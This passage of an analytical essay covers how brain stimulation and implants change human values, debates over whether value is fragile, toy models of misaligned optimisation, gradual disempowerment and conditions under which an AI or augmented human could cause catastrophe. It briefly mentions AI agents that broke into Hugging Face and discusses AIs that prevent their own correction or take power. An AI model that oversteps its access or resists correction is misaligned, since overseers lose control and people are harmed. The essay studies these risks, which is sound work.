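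Later experiments support the general finding better than the details. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) used weak electric currents instead of magnetic pulses. One arrangement of the current reduced blame for failed attempts to cause harm, as Young would have predicted, and the reverse arrangement increased blame for attempts that succeeded. But in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) point out that stimulating this area mainly affects judgments of attempted harm in some studies and judgments of accidental harm in others.

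*TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ* (Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of a different kind of judgement, about whether to harm one person to save several. Disrupting the same area made people less willing to do so when the harm was impersonal. The area therefore seems to matter for moral judgement, but no single account of its role fits all the results.

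When researchers report the size of such effects, it tends to be modest. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review, lists an experiment in which applying current to another area, behind the forehead, increased giving in a game of trust by 15%. In another experiment, stimulating the right temporoparietal junction made people 6.8% better at detecting lies.

It is also doubtful that Young's participants changed their values. They may still have believed that intentions matter but found it harder to take the woman's intention into account, just as a judge who mishears a witness may reach a different verdict without changing her view of the law. But an official who permanently lost the ability to weigh intentions would still treat people unjustly, even if her beliefs about justice stayed the same.

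### Implants that only read signals

Implants that only read brain signals, such as Neuralink's, cannot directly alter what a person wants. They could still do so indirectly, as a car or a telephone can, by changing what the person is able to do.

For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people who used brain-computer interfaces for medical reasons. A later article, *Consent in flux*, quotes a participant who said that the robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training. Another was annoyed with himself when the system carried out a wrong command, because he assumed he had not concentrated properly. Users like these treat the device as part of themselves and take responsibility for what it does.

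*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with people from the first human trial of an implant that monitored the brain and warned of epileptic seizures. People could come to feel that the device belonged to them, but it could also leave them feeling estranged from themselves.

These are changes in where people draw the line between themselves and a machine. Neither study measured participants' values before and after they began using a device, so there is no good evidence that implants that read brain activity change values, and hardly any evidence that they don't. The reports of ownership do support the worry that people merged with AI could lose track of which wishes were their own, since these users blamed themselves even for a simple decoder's errors.

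### From patients to enhanced people

Clinical evidence could easily underestimate how much a large enhancement would change someone's values. Doctors try to confine brain stimulation to circuits that control movement, and they turn it down when a patient's behaviour changes. Someone who wanted to be more driven, or a government that wanted more obedient soldiers, might turn it up. If the effects of dopamine drugs grow with the dose within the medical range, stronger interventions could well have stronger effects.

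The evidence might also overstate how much a brain device would change a healthy person's values. Parkinson's disease has already damaged the brains of most of these patients, and the treatments act on or near circuits for reward and emotion. A device that improved memory or arithmetic in a healthy person might leave those circuits alone. Medicine provides no rate of value change that would apply directly to such a device.

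These studies do show that people's pursuits can depend on fairly simple physical causes. A battery running down was enough to bring back Mr B.'s old taste in music. This makes the dangers that Rafferty and Benson-Tilsen describe more believable, but the new pursuits were all recognisably human. People took up gambling, sex, food, shopping and country music, and none came to want something as strange as a smooth surface for the Earth. Still, a compulsion can crowd out everything else a person cares about, and a familiar desire made extreme may be as close to an alien value as a human brain readily gets.

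Compulsions of this kind, such as gambling, usually harm the person who has them and make it harder for that person to seize power. A change that reduced sympathy for others but left planning and self-control intact would be far more dangerous. The reports of patients becoming more selfish are a reason to look for such changes, but they come from only a few families, so they can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

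Scale matters too. If a million people used the same device and it had an effect as common as the one in the DOMINION study, about

1,000,000 × 0.10 = 100,000

of them would acquire some new compulsion. Ordinary life also changes people's values, but it pushes them in many different directions. A popular implant could push a large group in the same one.

People who have an off switch may also choose not to use it. Mr B. enjoyed being Mr B. II and had no reason to want his old tastes back. The woman whose implant left her indifferent to her old friends might feel the same way.

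### A study that could settle more

In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) reply that the trials Gilbert and colleagues call for may be unable to show whether DBS directly causes personality changes. The right design depends on how a change appears. If it comes and goes with the current, as Mr B.'s did, researchers can switch the stimulator on and off without telling the patient when it is on. If it builds up over months, they need to compare treated patients with similar patients still waiting for the operation. Even then, a patient who can walk again may change her priorities because her life has improved, rather than because the current altered her motives.

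Researchers would also have to measure values more directly. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the record of an expert meeting, urges clinical teams to assess patients' goals and values systematically. Asking patients to rank their goals would provide some evidence, but choices that require them to give something up would be more convincing. In *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict* (Obeso, Moisa and colleagues, 2018), people weighed their own money against moral causes. Patients could make similar choices before and after treatment, while relatives independently reported how the patients behaved at home. Before the operation, patients could also write down which changes they would regard as a loss, so that their original opinion would be on record if they later disagreed with it.

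Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 17% and 7%, at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 160 people in each group. To distinguish 8% from 4%, they would need about 550. Early trials of brain implants are much smaller. If none of 30 participants changed, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

Large enhancements would need a separate test, which nobody can run until those enhancements exist. Blackford's proposal to proceed in moderate steps would let researchers repeat the measurements after each step and stop if values began to shift. This would work reasonably well for implants, which doctors can adjust. But researchers would have to compare genetically enhanced children with their unenhanced siblings, and wait for them all to grow up.

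## When does a difference in values become a catastrophe?

The patients who took up gambling and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face both seem to have had familiar values in unusual proportions. Whether a far more powerful being of that kind would ruin the future depends partly on whether the value fragility claim is true. If it is, an AI that nearly shares our values could be almost as bad for us as one that shares none of them. If not, developers have a lot of room for error. Civilisation could also go badly wrong more slowly, without any powerful being with strange values.

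### Futures with one thing missing

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He would welcome a strange future, even a galactic civilisation whose members enjoyed things he could never understand. But he thinks such a civilisation could only come from our wish for variety and discovery, and that a future without those values would be dull rather than exotic.

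Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy but not care whether they matched reality, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A third might value everything except conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible. He writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that not every omission would have this effect.

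Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind doesn't need anything like boredom to learn, because learning takes only a limited amount of exploration. For example, a woman who moved to a new city and cared only about good food might try 20 restaurants and then eat at the best one for the rest of her life. He thinks the human desire for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

These examples illustrate a more general claim that if two agents have slightly different values and one of them optimises the future very hard, the result will usually be worth very little by the other's values. According to Carlsmith, the closest thing to a formal argument for this is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody pushes it hard. For example, the number of books in a house is a fair sign of how much its owner reads, but a house with as many books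 as possible would have no room to sit and read. Two agents with slightly different values may likewise agree about ordinary situations and disagree completely about extreme ones. Carlsmith points out that this argument is not airtight, because it doesn't explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

Value fragility does not imply that small differences in values grow when people reflect. Suppose that two sisters disagree slightly about how much animals matter. After years of thought they might agree completely, and then neither would have anything to fear from a future the other designed, even if their values are fragile. Or they might end up further apart but still think each other's ideal futures were quite good, in which case their values are not fragile. The worst case requires both fragile values and growing disagreement, so that a small difference today leads to futures that are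 worthless to one sister or the other. Carlsmith treats whether people would converge on reflection as a separate, empirical question.

### Whether slight errors are like missing noses

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all reduce some value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. She compares his argument to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks human. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values may forget boredom. But programs that learn from many photographs hardly ever produce a face without a nose, so an AI that learns values from many examples may not omit boredom either.

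Grace adds that human values span a range, since people would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection. An AI whose values fell inside that range would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge. Pessimists therefore have to show not only that developers cannot align AI perfectly but that the remaining error will be too large, and nobody knows how large that is. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything.

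Yudkowsky himself partly supports a less demanding standard. *In Praise of Boredom* identifies sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might want to be friends with aliens that had evolved just these few things. Requiring these qualities in a machine is still demanding, but much less so than requiring a detailed copy of human morality.

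One weakness of the comparison with faces is that producing a typical face, like recognising a cat, tolerates more error than searching for the highest possible score. Grace implicitly recognises this when she doubts that useful AI systems will optimise as relentlessly as the theory assumes. Her objection is strong against the claim that every small error is fatal, but it does not show that small errors are safe in an agent that optimises for its values as hard as it can.

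### A worked example

A simple model shows what makes the difference. Suppose that people value two goods, x and y, which might be friendship and knowledge, and have 100 units of resources to divide between them. The value of the result to them is

V = √(x × y), where x + y = 100

The best division is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 50.

Now an agent that values only x takes charge. If it shifts the mix mildly, to 60 and 40, the value is √2,400, or about 49, so people lose almost nothing. If it shifts the mix to 100 and 0, the value is 0. The agent has the same values in both cases but optimises harder in the second.

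A second agent values both goods but gives y only a tenth of the weight. It maximises

x^0.9 × y^0.1

and settles at 90 and 10, which leaves people with √900, or 30. They lose 40% of the best possible value, even though this agent has optimised as hard as it can. More generally, if an agent of this type gives y a share w of the weight, people keep a fraction of the best value equal to

2√(w(1 − w))

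With a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, they lose only 2%. Even with a weight of 0.01 they keep about 20%, but with a weight of zero they keep nothing. So far, the model supports Grace's view.

A third agent has learned a simpler rule, which adds the goods instead of multiplying them. It maximises

0.51x + 0.49y

Near an even division, this rule closely approximates what people want. It correctly gives 50 and 50 a score of 50, and it gives 60 and 40 a score of 50.2, when the true value is about 49. But every unit the agent moves from y to x raises the score by 0.02, so the agent keeps moving units until y is gone and the value to people is zero.

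Grace writes that she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, but the third agent's difference is arguably one. Developers who tested that agent only on fairly balanced divisions might notice nothing wrong. But an agent that had also learned from very unbalanced cases would be less likely to adopt its rule, and human writing has many such cases, in stories about people who gained one thing and lost everything else.

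The result also depends on how the goods combine in people's own values. The table shows what share of the best possible value people keep under each division.

| What people value | 60 and 40 | 90 and 10 | 100 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x × y): they need both goods | 98% | 60% | 0% |
| x + y: either good can replace the other | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| √x + √y: they like a mixture but can do without one good | 99% | 89% | 71% |
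| The smaller of x and y, as with left and right shoes | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Human values probably include all these cases. People die without food no matter how much music they have, but a world without opera could still be very good. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which good an agent neglects.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a robot gradually changes a world with limited resources. People care about several attributes of this world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. If the world settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the robot can trade away anything above that level for more of an attribute in its objective.

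How much people lose depends on how low that level is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and limited resources prevent gains elsewhere from offsetting ever greater losses. Their example is a program that chooses what a website shows its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell it to maximise only the first two. The total value rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

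This loss is less alarming than the theorem suggests. In the illustration, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best website has 5 units of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a website that maximises the first two has about 7.1 units of each, for a total of 14.1. People would lose 29% of the value, which is bad but not a catastrophe. The loss can be unlimited only if something people value can become much worse than absent, which is perhaps true of well-being in a life of terrible suffering.

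Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can end up better off if they update the robot's objective at regular intervals. For example, once the website's designers saw the community suffering, they could add its well-being to the objective. The early gains would then be worth having because people could step in before the later losses. The ability to correct an agent is therefore at least as important as the accuracy of its first objective, which is why Carlsmith wants developers to aim for corrigible AI.

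### When many things have to go right

Real futures have far more than two important features. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so that a low score on any of them ruins the whole. A future that scored 100% on nine factors and 10% on the tenth would have an average score of 91% but would keep only 10% of the possible value. Small flaws would also add up. With ten factors at 90% each, the future would keep

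0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, extends this to hundreds of factors and suggests that the average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a nearly ideal one. Two hundred independent factors that average about 79% each would be enough to produce that figure.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to a future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or poverty. They argue that even this civilisation might miss most of what it could have achieved. It might, for instance, treat conscious software as property, or stay within one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of their argument, adds that for most such issues, no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

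Their way of measuring value makes this conclusion easier to test. They count a future as having 10% of the value of the best one if getting it for certain would be as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. So if the happy civilisation has only 10% of the possible value, we should give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Most people would probably refuse. If they would still refuse after careful thought, the happy civilisation is worth more than 10% of the best future by their own values, and those values are less fragile than the product of factors suggests.

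Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. It also stretches the word "catastrophe". A permanent loss of most of the future's potential value is an existential catastrophe by definition, but the people in this civilisation would not think they were living through one. Failing to fill a galaxy is very different from killing everyone on Earth, and a person can care much more about the second without being mistaken.

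An outcome can be a narrow target and still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. A good future might be possible in the same way if people who wanted one could keep working towards it. An agent with other values would be dangerous partly because it could stop them.

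### Differences among humans

If slight differences in values made futures worthless, people would have reason to fear one another as well as AI. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith argues that the usual reasoning sets no clear lower limit on the size of the differences that matter. Some of his friends think that endless repetition of a perfect experience would be fine, or that a pleasant illusion is as good as the real thing. Yudkowsky thinks either would ruin the future.

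Moral theories that agree in practice today could also come to disagree. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both would support a new hospital, but with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, and the second might prefer it to be empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about well-being, which may consist in pleasure, in getting what you want, or in goods such as knowledge and friendship. Money and health usually help on all three views, but future technology could create beings that feel constant bliss and have no knowledge or friends.

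Carlsmith takes the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. Reading a moving book may slightly change a woman's values. If every difference in values is fatal, she can't trust even her later self with the future, and only her present self should rule. He doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky, but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead toward it.

We may not need to assume that humans would all reach much the same values on reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A difference in emphasis need not do much harm. In the model above, suppose that Ann gives 60% of the weight to x and 40% to y, while Ben does the reverse. If Ann decides everything, Ben still gets 92% of his best possible value. If their weights are 90% and 10% instead, again reversed, he gets only 17%. Some humans would therefore make good rulers by one another's values and others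 would make terrible ones, which roughly fits the historical record.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would use the universe far better than a machine that made paperclips. But he also thinks much of the danger comes from assuming that someone rules unchecked. Laws, incentives and a balance of power now keep our neighbours from becoming dictators, so we don't find out what they would do with that power. An augmented human with ordinary values might still be dangerous if her enhancement gave her power that nobody else could check.

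A reader of the essay also argues that if it were always bad for us when powerful beings with different values joined the world, population growth would be bad for us too, because each new person has slightly different values and reduces our share of power. Yet few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader therefore doubts that adding AI systems of roughly human ability would be bad in itself, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. This is a good objection to treating every difference in values as a threat, but it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, because newborn humans need other people for decades and never become millions of times more capable than their parents.

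AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* treats differences in values among humans as a source of existential risk from AI. If AI gave one person or faction the power to reshape the world, an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could produce a future that most other people would regard as a disaster.

### Whether many agents are safer than one

Carlsmith doubts that competition among many AIs would be enough to keep humans safe, though many people hope it would be safer than having one ruler. An AI that wants staples, one that wants drawing pins and one that wants paperclips may trade peacefully with one another, but all the humans could still be dead. Humans need enough power to protect themselves, or need agents who care about them to have that power.

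The model with two goods suggests that competition might help if people can enjoy the goods separately. Suppose that one agent wants only x, another wants only y, and each controls half the resources. Together they produce 50 units of each good, which is exactly what people wanted, although neither agent shares human values. This works when, for example, one region makes films and another grows food, but it fails if the goods have to occur together. If half the inhabitants of a world had friendship without knowledge, and the other half had knowledge without friendship, each half would be worth √(50 × 0) = 0.

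If none of the agents wants anything that humans value, dividing the world among them does not improve it. If one agent in a hundred has human values and controls 1% of the resources, people get about 1% of the best possible value. That could still support a great many good lives if the other 99 agents leave that share alone.

Competition can also restrain agents, whatever their goals. Grace notes that even very bad people mostly behave tolerably because crime isn't in their interest, so society can live with a wider range of values than it approves of. She expects the tolerable range to be narrower for more capable beings. But competition could also eliminate much of what people value, as Bostrom feared for minds that copy themselves.

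### Losing control without a takeover

Competition could also lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy stops depending on people without anyone seizing power. They argue that states and cultures could also stop depending on people, and that voting and spending might then be too weak to keep these systems serving human interests.

The effect on the state could be as important as the effect on wages. A government that draws 80% of its revenue from its citizens' work has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, but if that share fell to 5% and AI companies supplied the rest, it could ignore a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. Even dictators have needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse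 to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would not refuse, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began. Laws that AI systems wrote and interpreted could also become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI help.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroys its believers usually dies out with them, which has limited how harmful successful ideas can be. AI systems that create and spread ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models, some of which can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily rather than because it helped people.

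Each step in handing work and decisions to AI could look sensible to whoever took it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defences might fear a neighbour that did not. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI was about to take over, so fewer people would be able to do the work even if society later wanted humans to do it again.

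Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop the process even if they noticed it, because the same companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. They also argue that when one part of society keeps another in check, as when governments regulate markets, this may only move the problem. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would depend completely on a state that no longer needed them.

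These replies show only that safeguards could fail. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still answer to them. Retired people do little paid work in most countries, yet governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. But retired people also have working relatives, and human officials carry out the laws that protect them. No country has yet shown that voting rights survive when almost nobody's work matters, so the historical evidence doesn't settle the question.

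Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but little influence over the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking early signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

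### Conditions for a catastrophe

A being's different values can lead it to cause a catastrophe through its own power only if several conditions hold at once. The table applies these conditions to an AI agent and an augmented human.

| Condition | AI agent | Augmented human |
|---|---|---|
| It gives little or no weight to something that people can't do without | Possible, because training may give it values that nobody intended | Less likely, because the person starts with human values, but a change that removed sympathy could be enough |
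| It pushes its own aims to extremes | Developers want agents that persist, though present ones are often inconsistent | Most people are content with limited success, but an implant might create an obsession |
| Nobody can match its power | Many copies with the same goals could act together | One person could not do this alone and would need followers, a state or a large lead in technology |
| Neither scruples nor self-interest restrain it | This depends on its training and on what it would gain from peace | Family, law and property all give the person reasons for restraint |
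| People cannot reverse the damage | Likely if it can prevent its own correction | Less likely while the person is mortal and depends on others |

Great power makes several of the other conditions easier to meet. An agent that nobody can match has less reason to keep the peace, and it can also prevent people from correcting it. But power alone isn't enough, since a very powerful agent that cared about people, or that refused to act without their consent, would fail the first condition or the fourth.

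The first condition is stricter for a loss of value than for extinction. A ruler who did not care about art would make the world worse, but one who did not care whether people had food or air could kill everyone.

An emulated brain falls between the two columns, because it would begin with human values but could copy itself. If the emulation left out the original person's sympathy for others, it might meet every condition in the table.

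Gradual disempowerment is an exception to most of this list. It requires only that institutions stop giving weight to people's needs and that people cannot regain control once they notice. Augmented humans might slow the process, because companies and governments that relied on their work would still depend on some humans. But this would protect ordinary people only if the augmented humans chose to share the benefits.
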